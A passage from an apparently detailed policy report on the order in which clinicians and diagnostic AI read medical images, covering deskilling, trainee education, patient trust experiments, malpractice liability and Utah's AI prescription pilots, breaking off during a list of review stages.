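Given the later studies, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seems less likely than it did from the Polish result alone. But the studies don't rule out that doctors search less carefully without AI during a period when they often have it.

### Would going first prevent a loss of skill?

None of the three studies can answer this, because judging first in a live colonoscopy would mean inspecting the whole bowel twice.

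Going first is easier with still images, and it might plausibly help preserve clinicians' search skills. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A radiologist who can't yet see the AI's marks has to search the whole mammogram, and so keeps practising that search.

However, they also cite a mammography experiment in which physicians became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Radiologists who know AI marks will follow might therefore keep searching, but less carefully.

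A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to spend a year or more reading cases either before or while seeing the AI output, then compare how well they read without AI. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

### Trainees who never learn to work alone

The argument for going first is stronger for trainees, who may never acquire the skill that experienced clinicians could lose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review with advice for ultrasound specialists, warns that people who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognise its mistakes. The review acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of skill loss in this profession. The Norwegian results don't help much here, because even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

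AI triage could also deprive trainees of practice. *Radiology AI training and assessment*, a paper on UK training, asks whether trainees would have enough X-rays left if software reported the normal ones by itself, and whether the rest would distort their idea of what is normal. Requiring trainees to judge before they see AI output can't solve this problem, because the X-rays that software reports by itself would never reach them.

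Training standards tend to address when in their careers clinicians start using AI. For example, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants doctors to have basic competence in standard endoscopy, and recommends avoiding over-reliance and continuously monitoring performance (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). In the United States, the hospital group Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). It is hard to find a training body that requires trainees to answer each case before they see the AI's output.

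Trials of AI in training have instead tested whether AI can teach at all. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

*Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, a trial of heart ultrasound training, reported less favourable results. Trainees taught traditionally scored 15.8 out of 25, and those taught with AI scored 13.4. Three months later the scores were 14.9 and 13.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that AI-assisted training was no worse, but they had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five points, a fifth of the scale. Neither trial compared trainees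 who answered first with trainees who saw the AI's answer first.

Even without such a trial, requiring a first answer is a reasonable precaution in training because it poses little risk to patients. A senior doctor usually checks a trainee's work, so the trainee's first answer doesn't have to determine treatment. Trainees would also need to see biopsy results or an expert's reading afterwards, because they could learn the software's mistakes if they compared their answers only with its output.

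### What potential patients preferred

The best evidence on trust comes from two online experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues. The second, with 570 people in Germany, varied whether the doctor gave the patient an assessment before looking at the AI's output. Participants read four short stories in which they were patients at an eye clinic, for example with a suspected retinal detachment. The groups also differed in the AI the doctor used: none, AI that highlighted features in the images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

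| How the doctor decided | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlighted features, doctor first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, concurrent | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, participants trusted the decisions about half a point more if the doctor had judged first, which brought trust back to roughly its level without AI. The order made almost no difference when the AI only highlighted features. If the aim is trust, these results therefore don't support a rule that hides every kind of AI output until the doctor has judged.

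Participants' willingness to follow the advice varied less. With diagnostic AI, it was 0.29 points higher when the doctor went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every story ended with a worrying finding that needed action, so most participants may have wanted to follow the advice however the doctor reached it. The order might matter more when a doctor tells a patient that nothing is wrong.

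Participants' comments suggest why they preferred the doctor to go first. Many worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor, and some wanted the AI as a second opinion. One found the use of AI reassuring only because the doctors had stated their diagnosis beforehand.

The experiment may not predict how real patients would react. The participants were 25 years old on average, 72% were women, and most were employees studying part-time. Two of the four stories involved glaucoma and diabetic eye disease, which are more common in older people. Real patients also know their doctor, feel ill or frightened, and can ask questions.

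Patients may not notice whether the clinician or the AI went first, either. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 people who had just read four descriptions of the process but could not correctly say whether the doctor had given an assessment before looking at the AI's output. The results were much the same when everyone who failed such checks was included. A woman at breast screening does not normally meet the radiologists who read her mammogram, so the order could affect her trust only if someone told her about it.

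The stories also left out how accurate each workflow was. People who prefer the doctor to go first might change their minds if they learned that doctors missed more disease that way.

### Is either benefit worth some accuracy?

Preserving a skill is worthwhile only if clinicians will still need it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. Reading images without AI could become unnecessary in the same way, but hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors still need them to have that skill.

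A rough calculation shows how much accuracy it might be worth giving up to protect skills. Suppose going first results in 5 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases while the AI is running, but prevents a loss of skill that would result in 60 fewer per 1,000 whenever the AI is unavailable, which is about the size of the Polish decline. The gains then equal the losses if the AI is unavailable for about 8% of cases. If it is unavailable for only 1%, going first is worthwhile only if it results in less than about 0.6 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 while the AI is running.

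Losing skill does harm even while the AI is running, because clinicians become worse at noticing its mistakes. The experiments that compared reading orders were too short to measure this harm. If it is large, clinicians who judge first could at first be slightly less accurate than those who see the AI output straight away, but more accurate after a few years. That would happen only if going first preserves skill, which nobody has shown.

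Periodic practice without AI could take much less time than going first on every case. If going first adds ten seconds to each mammogram, a radiologist who reads 300 a day would spend almost 17 extra hours over 20 working days. Reading 200 old mammograms without AI in the same period, at a minute each, would take less than three and a half hours. No patient would lose the benefit of the software, and because the diagnoses are already known, the radiologist would find out which cancers they had missed. German screening radiologists already assess a set of test cases every year.

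Practice without AI may not be enough to preserve clinicians' skills. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, but they still found fewer adenomas than before. If they had become careless rather than less able, more practice might not help. Tests might also miss carelessness, because a radiologist who knows they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Hospitals would therefore also need to monitor how well clinicians do on ordinary cases without AI.

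The case for giving up accuracy to gain trust is weaker. Trust improves patients' health mainly by making them more likely to accept the care they need, and the German experiment did not clearly show that they are more likely to accept it when the clinician goes first. AI that only highlights features earned at least as much trust without a fixed order, so it is an alternative where highlighting is enough. Participants also wanted to know whether anyone had tested the software and whether the doctor questioned its results. Doctors could explain this in a few minutes without changing the diagnosis, but Schaffernak and colleagues did not test whether the explanation would raise trust as much as going first did.

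## How does the order affect legal liability?

Clinicians who judge a case before they see the AI output may be easier to defend if they miss a disease and the patient sues. American researchers have tested this idea on mock jurors. Courts have set few precedents on medical AI, so lawyers mostly have to apply older negligence rules.

### What a patient has to prove

In England and the United States, patients who sue over a missed diagnosis usually claim negligence. Suppose a radiologist clears a mammogram that shows a small, ragged mass, and 18 months later the woman learns that she has cancer there. To win, she has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt, and breached it by falling below the standard of care. She also has to prove causation, meaning that a proper reading would have led to earlier treatment and a better result, and that she suffered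 actual harm, such as a cancer that spread in the meantime.

Missing a cancer doesn't prove a breach of duty, since careful radiologists miss some too. English doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). This test comes from *Bolam* (1957). In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. Each American state has its own rules, but in most the test is whether the doctor used the care and skill that colleagues would ordinarily use in the same circumstances.

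### A required order as evidence

A required reading order matters mainly as evidence of whether a doctor breached the duty of care. English judges already use clinical guidelines in this way, according to Berz. Following a guideline is strong evidence that a doctor acted reasonably, unless the guideline itself is flawed, and a doctor who departed from it needs to explain why. She is referring to guidelines from national bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS. A court would probably give less weight to one hospital's protocol. She also thinks doctors who use a device beyond its intended scope will find it harder to justify relying on its output.

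American doctors may use a device off-label, but a patient's lawyer can still show the jury an instruction to read the images before seeing the AI's marks. States differ in how much weight they give to manufacturers' instructions and hospital policies. These documents are generally treated as evidence and don't decide the case, because expert witnesses can testify about what radiologists do in practice. If most radiologists open the marks straight away, a jury may conclude that doing so is ordinary care.

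In German lung screening, the order is a legal condition of the service, so a radiologist who opens the AI's marks before reading the scan has broken the law. The patient would normally still have to show that the breach caused the harm. German law eases that burden after a gross error, and a court would have to decide whether opening the marks early was such an error.

Whether a clinician followed the required order rarely settles a case, mainly because of causation. English and American courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, breast radiologists followed wrong AI advice almost as often when they judged first as when they saw the advice early. At face value, judging first would have prevented only about 6% of those errors.

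Seeing the AI output first would have to more than double the risk of an error for the order to be its probable cause. Berz describes an English case about contraceptive pills and cardiovascular disease in which the court considered a similar "doubling of the risk" test. She adds that judges are reluctant to treat population statistics as proof of what happened to one patient. None of the experiments that compared reading orders among clinicians found that errors came close to doubling.

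A patient could avoid this problem by using evidence from her own case, since a saved first judgment can help either side. If the software stores a first judgment of "suspicious" and then a change to "normal" after the AI found nothing, she can show when the radiologist dropped the concern.

Missing records can also count against a hospital. In *Keefe*, one of the English cases Berz discusses, an employer had failed to make compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, so the court declined to draw the conclusion the patient wanted. A hospital that requires an unaided first reading but doesn't save it could face a similar argument about whether it had a duty to keep that record. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, a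 minimum that would be too short for a woman who discovers her cancer after 18 months.

### What mock jurors thought

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues have run two experiments on how AI affects blame. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The story had five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

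The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied the radiologist's workflow. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the story. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving a drug that can worsen bleeding, the treating doctor orders a CT scan to check for a brain bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

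Researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked before seeing the AI output and again afterwards. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Found against the radiologist |
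|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025: AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| 2025: AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| 2026: AI found the bleed, radiologist read before and after | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The two 2026 versions differ by 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 33 by a rough calculation, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The figure for two readings is also close to the 2025 result without AI. Contradicting a correct AI seems to have made radiologists look worse, and reading the scan before seeing the AI's output seems to have removed most of that effect.

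But the experiment measured blame, and the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so it provides no evidence that reading first prevents missed bleeds. The researchers expect reading first to prevent them by reducing anchoring on the AI's answer, but AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* makes clear that this is a presumption. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that measuring accuracy requires a different kind of study, in which radiologists read the same cases under different workflows.

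The version in which the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI output also included a second reading, so participants may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the order. Separating the two would require a third version, in which the radiologist sees the AI output first and then reads the scan twice. AuntMinnie suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist in the story had rejected the machine's finding.

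Participants also decided alone and online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. They considered only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, while a patient who sues would also have to prove causation. Nobody has tested whether a prior reading helps a radiologist when the AI misses the disease too. The results are less relevant outside the United States, since judges decide medical negligence cases in England and Germany without a jury.

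Bettelheim (2026) reported on the 2025 experiment for Axios on 23 November 2026, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. His article gives the 72.9% figure for the brain bleed and a similar one, 78.7%, for a missed lung cancer that the AI had found. The experiment did not vary the order of reading. Its most useful result for radiologists is that participants blamed them less when they knew how often the AI was wrong, whether or not the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

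Radiologists who fear blame could order tests they think unnecessary. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and further tests for patients. If radiologists in the German PRAIM study had accepted every safety-net alert to protect themselves, as many as 1,156 more mammograms would have gone to a consensus conference.

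In an earlier set of experiments by Tobia and colleagues, potential jurors were "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in choosing treatments for individual patients, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Taken together, these experiments suggest that American doctors face more legal risk when they reject AI advice than when they accept it.

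### Three possible lawsuits

Suppose an English radiologist, following her hospital's clinician-first protocol, reads a mammogram and records it as normal. She then opens the software's output, which marks nothing. The patient turns out to have cancer. Following the protocol helps the radiologist's defence because a responsible group of her colleagues accepts it, but it doesn't show that she looked carefully. If expert witnesses agree that any competent radiologist would have noticed the mass, she has breached her duty even though she followed the protocol. A log showing that she recorded "normal" after two seconds would make her position much worse.

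The woman could also argue under *Bolitho* that the protocol itself has no logical basis. That would be hard to prove while the experiments show so little difference between the orders.

In another case, an American hospital requires radiologists to read chest scans before seeing the software's marks. One of its radiologists opens the marks straight away because good trials have found that concurrent reading detects more cancers. He overlooks a nodule that the software left unmarked. The patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital wrote its policy to prevent this kind of mistake. The radiologist can call experts to explain the trials, and in many states he can argue that a respectable minority of doctors works the same way.

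The doctor's defence would be stronger if his department had reviewed the trials and changed the policy before the patient arrived. A doctor who breaks a local rule has to persuade a jury that the new method was reasonable and that it was reasonable to adopt it without the hospital's agreement. The patient still has to show that the doctor would probably have found the nodule by reading first. In German lung screening, by contrast, better trial results would not make it lawful to depart from the required order.

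The software marks the ragged mass, but the third radiologist decides that it is harmless, and it turns out to be cancer. Berz argues that under English law, her disagreement with the software is not negligent in itself. If a body such as NICE has endorsed the software for this use, she will need a clinical reason for rejecting its advice, such as a note that the mass had looked the same for six years. General unease about AI would not count.

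In the United States, the mock-juror results suggest that this case carries the most legal risk of the three for the radiologist. Her lawyer should tell the jury how often the software raises false alarms, because jurors who know only about the one correct alert can't judge how reasonable it was to reject it. In PRAIM, even among the alerts that radiologists accepted, about four in five did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

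Accepting AI advice carries some risk too. Berz gives the example of a clinician who stops investigating because a diagnostic tool failed to flag a brain tumour. Relying on the tool is normally reasonable if a respected body recommends it. But it may be negligent if the clinician ignored the tool's known limits or other signs of disease, or if a life was at stake and nobody could tell why the tool reached its conclusion.

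### Does a more accurate AI create a duty to follow it?

Berz argues that an AI's better average performance is not enough to create a legal duty. Negligence depends on whether a doctor acted reasonably with a particular patient. An AI that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform a given radiologist, and it may do worse for patients who are underrepresented in its training data. Doctors also can't easily judge when a system will fail if they don't know how it works.

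She accepts that a duty could arise under stricter conditions. A regulator must have approved the software, a body such as NICE must have endorsed it, and doctors must know enough about its data and limits to use it sensibly. Doctors must also be able to understand the basis for a particular output in clinical terms, for example from a heat map, before they have to follow it. If these conditions are met, a doctor who rejects the advice should have to explain why.

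The opposite view is that courts will require doctors to use AI before all these conditions are met. Froomkin and colleagues (2019), quoted by Berz, predicted that once a machine is demonstrably better, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of diagnosis. English courts could use *Bolitho* to impose this requirement, because it lets them reject an accepted practice that no longer makes sense. Berz herself notes that these courts have already questioned doctors who failed to use available diagnostic technology when the harm was unlikely but serious.

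The reply is strongest on opacity. Economists often judge a precaution by whether it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Berz objects that nobody can do this calculation for an individual patient if the AI's workings are hidden. But doctors prescribe drugs based on average results in trials, sometimes without fully knowing how the drugs work. Researchers can likewise count an AI's errors without knowing how it produces them, as they did for breast screening in MASAI and PRAIM. And when the AI is far more accurate than doctors, as in Microsoft's simulated cases, it is less plausible that a particular doctor is better than the AI.

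A clinician-first workflow could supply the comparison that Berz thinks is missing, because a hospital that stores thousands of unaided first judgments can see how each radiologist compares with the software. A radiologist whose record was clearly worse than the software's would find it harder to justify routinely rejecting its advice.

For now, Berz's account fits English law better. A doctor can't judge from a general accuracy figure whether to trust one output, and Berz cites evidence that some hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. But the two positions will probably converge. She agrees that if doctors come to rely on an AI system routinely, using it may become part of ordinary competence. The remaining dispute is whether a court can impose the duty because of the statistics alone, before the profession has accepted the software.

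A duty to use AI would not determine whether radiologists must judge first, since they could consult the software before or after reading the images themselves. If they also had to follow its advice, their first judgment would affect the diagnosis much less, although it might still help preserve their skills or reveal the software's mistakes.

### Hospitals, manufacturers and the call for protection

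Hospitals can be liable for their staff and for their own failures. In England, an NHS hospital is normally liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, so a patient may sue both the radiologist's company and the hospital. The claim could include the hospital's own choices about the order, such as requiring an unaided reading but leaving no time for one, or setting its viewer to display the AI's marks immediately when, according to the label, they should come later. American rules also require "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination caused by clinical algorithms, according to the American Medical Association.

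Manufacturers can face claims that their software was defective or that their warnings were inadequate. If the instructions tell radiologists to read the scan first, the manufacturer can argue in its defence that a radiologist who opened the software's marks early misused the product. A statement that the doctor makes the final decision can also protect the manufacturer and work against the doctor in court. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer in an Alabama wrongful death case about software that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have restricted defences of this kind.

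Bettelheim's report on the mock-juror research also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to the belief that the human operator controls the technology.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants to change this. In late October 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party pay for another's legal losses. The AMA argues that everyone involved should answer for their own part, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for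 clinical AI*.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It said that hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for any resulting harmful errors, and that AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also worries about systems that make plausible recommendations from incomplete or outdated data that the doctor cannot verify.

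There is a good case for protecting doctors when the hospital chose the software, since the hospital can test it and negotiate with the vendor. Broader protection could weaken doctors' reasons to check the output. It could also leave patients without compensation if the developer's contract shifts responsibility back to the doctor. This may be why the AMA also wants changes to insurance and contracts.

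The AMA's proposal would also make the reading order matter more. If protection depends on using the product "as intended", a radiologist who opens a second-reader device's marks early could lose that protection. Manufacturers and hospitals would then have a reason to argue about the order in every case, even when it didn't affect the diagnosis.

### Do patients have to be told?

Some American states, including Texas, have statutes requiring doctors to tell patients when they use AI. Elsewhere, whether doctors must do so depends largely on informed consent, the rule that they must give patients the information they need to accept or refuse care. In states that follow *Canterbury v. Spence*, a leading American case, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* that this includes the use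 of any AI that plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis. Courts already treat it as important when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside company reads a scan.

Rodriguez's proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge the AI's role, but not to explain how it works or offer care without it. The reading order could affect when this duty applies. An AI that drafts the report clearly contributes to the diagnosis. If a radiologist reads first and the software's output matches the radiologist's reading, its contribution is smaller, though a patient might still want to know that it could have changed the result.

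English law also requires doctors to tell patients about significant risks, following the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery*. Berz concludes that patients should know when AI plays a meaningful role. If doctors know that a system works less well for a group the patient belongs to, they may have to disclose that too. A lack of testing in that group may not create this duty alone.

Neither rule clearly requires doctors to tell patients whether the clinician or the AI went first. The German patient-trust experiment suggests that people care about the order, but it doesn't clearly show that the order affects whether they would follow the doctor's advice. That matters in court because patients who complain that a doctor didn't tell them about a risk generally have to show that they would have chosen differently if they had known.

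## What should be done when the evidence favours another order?

Suppose a breast screening programme reads 100,000 mammograms a year under a clinician-first rule. A radiologist judges each mammogram unaided, and the software then shows an alert if its result differs. Researchers run a large, careful trial comparing this workflow with AI triage, in which the software clears the least suspicious half of the mammograms and radiologists read the rest with the software's marks visible. Radiologists find 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women with triage and 6.0 without it, and triage halves the number of readings. The programme would find 50 more cancers a year with triage, but the rule still requires a radiologist to read every mammogram first.

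This trial is hypothetical. The Swedish and Spanish trials compared AI triage with double reading without AI, not with a clinician-first workflow that also used AI. But their results make such a finding plausible, and a programme should decide beforehand how it would respond.

### Fifty more cancers a year

The argument from patient benefit is that keeping the rule delays diagnosis for about 50 women a year. Nobody can identify these women at the time, because each receives an ordinary all-clear. A woman whose cancer the software cleared would be identifiable and would probably hire a lawyer. Her case would be more visible, but she would not have suffered greater harm.

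The best reply is that 50 is a net figure. Triage might find 80 cancers that the old workflow would miss, but miss 30 that the old workflow would find. Even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that humans would not, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine. Some of the 80 cancers might also never have caused harm. The programme could justify the change to the 30 women whose cancers were missed only if most of the extra cancers were worth finding.

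Fair access is a stronger argument where radiologists are scarce. At a minute each, 50,000 fewer readings would free more than 800 hours a year, which radiologists could spend on women waiting for further tests. Utah has used a similar argument for letting AI renew prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* cites the shortage of providers in rural areas. But access can become an excuse for giving poorer places a cheaper service, and a clinic with few doctors may be the last to notice that its software has started to fail. The programme would need to show that triage works on rural clinics' equipment and explain how it will use the freed hours.

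The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) opposed the renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, as a precaution. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately and objected that it had learned of the state's agreement only afterwards. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board, but the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal.

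In screening, precaution matters most for failures that a trial can't reveal. A faulty software update could cause errors in mammogram readings across a whole region, whereas a tired radiologist may misread one session's mammograms. Keeping the old workflow is also risky if it finds fewer cancers. A gradual change that the programme can reverse would limit both risks.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. If no clinician looked at a mammogram, it is hard to say who should explain the result to the woman. But the law can assign responsibility without dictating whether the clinician or the AI judges first. Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under a named physician's licence, and the companies must insure themselves against claims. This gives an injured patient someone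 to sue, but a physician who never saw the prescription can't explain it. For triage, it would be fairer to make the screening programme answer for mammograms that its software clears.

Defenders of professional judgment add that clinicians notice things nobody asked the software to look for. But judgment doesn't always improve the result. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, although such tasks cover only part of clinical work. A programme could preserve judgment where someone has a reason to use it, for example by letting a radiographer who sees a change in a woman's skin send her mammogram to a radiologist whatever score the AI gave it.

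### What evidence should be enough to change the rule

The trial has to compare the required order with the proposed one, using the same software in both groups. If the control group had no AI, the trial could not show whether the clinician-first workflow also benefits from the software.

Before they see the results, the researchers should also state a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they are prepared to accept. The trial must rule out a loss larger than this. In MASAI, the Swedish triage trial, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. At the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Statistics can't show whether 35 is acceptable, so patients should have a say in choosing the margin.

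A trial with a narrow non-inferiority margin has to be very large. MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, and it ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers only because the AI group had fewer of them. If both groups had had the same number, the confidence interval would have extended to an increase of about 35%, so the trial would have missed its target. By a rough calculation, a trial of two equally good workflows would need about 270,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase, and few programmes could run a trial that large. It would be reasonable to change the rule provisionally if triage found more serious cancers without more false alarms, and to make the change permanent only after the interval cancer results were known.

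An overall gain can hide a loss for some patients. Suppose triage finds 60 more cancers among 90,000 women but 10 fewer among another 10,000 with the densest breasts. Despite the net gain of 50, the programme should keep full human reading for the second group, at least until it knows more. About 60 cancers would be expected in that group, so a difference of 10 could easily be chance. Researchers therefore need to plan for such groups when they decide how many women to recruit.

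The severity of errors matters as much as their number. Missing a fast-growing invasive cancer does far more harm than missing an in situ cancer that might never have spread. The trial report should therefore list missed cancers by type and grade, and separate false alarms that needed only another image from those that led to a biopsy. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, reviewers similarly score disagreements between the AI and the physician for risk.

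Finally, a trial tests only one version of the software, so before installing an update, a screening programme should run it on stored mammograms with known outcomes, including cancers that the old version missed. The programme also needs a plan for going back if something goes wrong. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses the autonomous pathway and restores full physician review. Screening programmes rarely get such a quick warning, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear, so they would have to watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the share of mammograms that the software clears.

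### Why a result may not apply elsewhere

Triage by the same software can be safe for one group of patients and unsafe for another. Suppose software that reads mammograms wrongly clears 5% of women with cancer and correctly clears 60% of women without it. In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, about 1 in 2,000 of the cleared women has the disease. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where 6% have cancer, about 1 in 190 of the cleared women has it. Clearing mammograms without a human reading is therefore roughly ten times as risky in the clinic, even though the software is equally accurate in both settings.

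The contrast between the veterinary radiologists and the doctors using GPT-4 suggests that clinicians may also respond differently to different kinds of output. A hospital therefore can't use a trial of software that marks images to determine which order suits a chatbot.

Utah's change to the Doctronic agreement takes account of this problem. At first, the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, hundreds of easy renewals for one type of drug could have let a riskier type enter the second phase when the physicians had hardly checked it.

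### Who should have to prove their case

The party with the burden of proof will often lose, because trials large enough to detect small differences are hard to run. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that a member submitted to ALEC, an American association of state legislators, would put much of the burden on regulators. A new restriction on what licensed AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. The regulator would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive way to address it. The Utah medical board took the opposite approach in its letter and wanted the AI to stop until the state had discussed the pilot further.

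A company that wants to remove a human reading should first have to show that this is safe, because it controls the software and will profit from the change. The more harm a mistake could cause, the more evidence the company should have to provide. Once a sound trial has met criteria that the regulator set in advance, the regulator should have to change the rule or explain what evidence is still missing. It should have less time to do so if the rule never had direct evidence behind it, as with the German rule on reading order for lung scans.

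The company should help pay for the trial, but independent researchers should run it. Some comparisons will attract no commercial money, particularly if the likely finding is that a hospital can use its existing software just as well in another order. Public programmes would have to fund those.

### Five legal routes

| Route | Who can use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New labelling | The manufacturer, with the regulator's authorisation where the law requires it | The new label doesn't override a statute or programme standard, and the manufacturer may not want to pay for a study |
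| Research exemption | Researchers with ethical approval and any permits the law requires | It covers only the study, so the old rule returns when the study ends |
| Time-limited waiver | Usually a company, by applying to an agency with power to relax the rule | It may expire before the results arrive, or continue through routine renewals |
| Rule based on measured performance | A legislature, regulator or screening programme | Sites may improve the measured figure without improving care |
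| Mandatory review date | Whoever makes the rule | The rule-maker may renew it without new evidence |

The programme in our example would probably need more than one of these. If the software's label covers only second reading, the manufacturer has to seek authorisation for triage. The programme then has to change its own standard. If a statute also requires a human reading, only the legislature or a body with delegated powers can remove that requirement.

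Waivers are quicker, but they apply only to rules that the agency granting them can relax. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for evidence that the product works, benchmarks for moving between phases and a plan for moving back, according to its *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The three-year maximum would be just enough to screen women for one year and follow them for two.

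However, a Utah waiver can't lift federal device law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, but the agency could change its mind. A federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would go further, letting AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. By the end of a ten-year waiver, the software would have changed so often that the original evidence would barely apply to it.

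A performance-based rule would let a programme choose any order as long as it met limits on, say, interval cancers and recalls. This directly addresses what matters to patients, but small sites produce too little data to show whether they meet the limits. A site that screens 5,000 women would have about nine interval cancers on average, but chance alone could produce anywhere from 4 to 15. The regulator would have to combine data from several sites or years, which would delay the discovery of a problem.

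A review date is the least burdensome option, and every rule about whether the clinician or the AI goes first should have one. It works only if the rule also specifies who must collect the evidence. For a clinician-first rule, collecting the evidence means saving the first judgment, the AI output and the final decision for each case. Automatic expiry would put more pressure on the rule-maker, but a useful safeguard could lapse because a committee failed to meet.

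### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's newest prescribing pilot loosens human review in stages. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. It can't prescribe tablets, and it excludes people who are pregnant or have severe acne.

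Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
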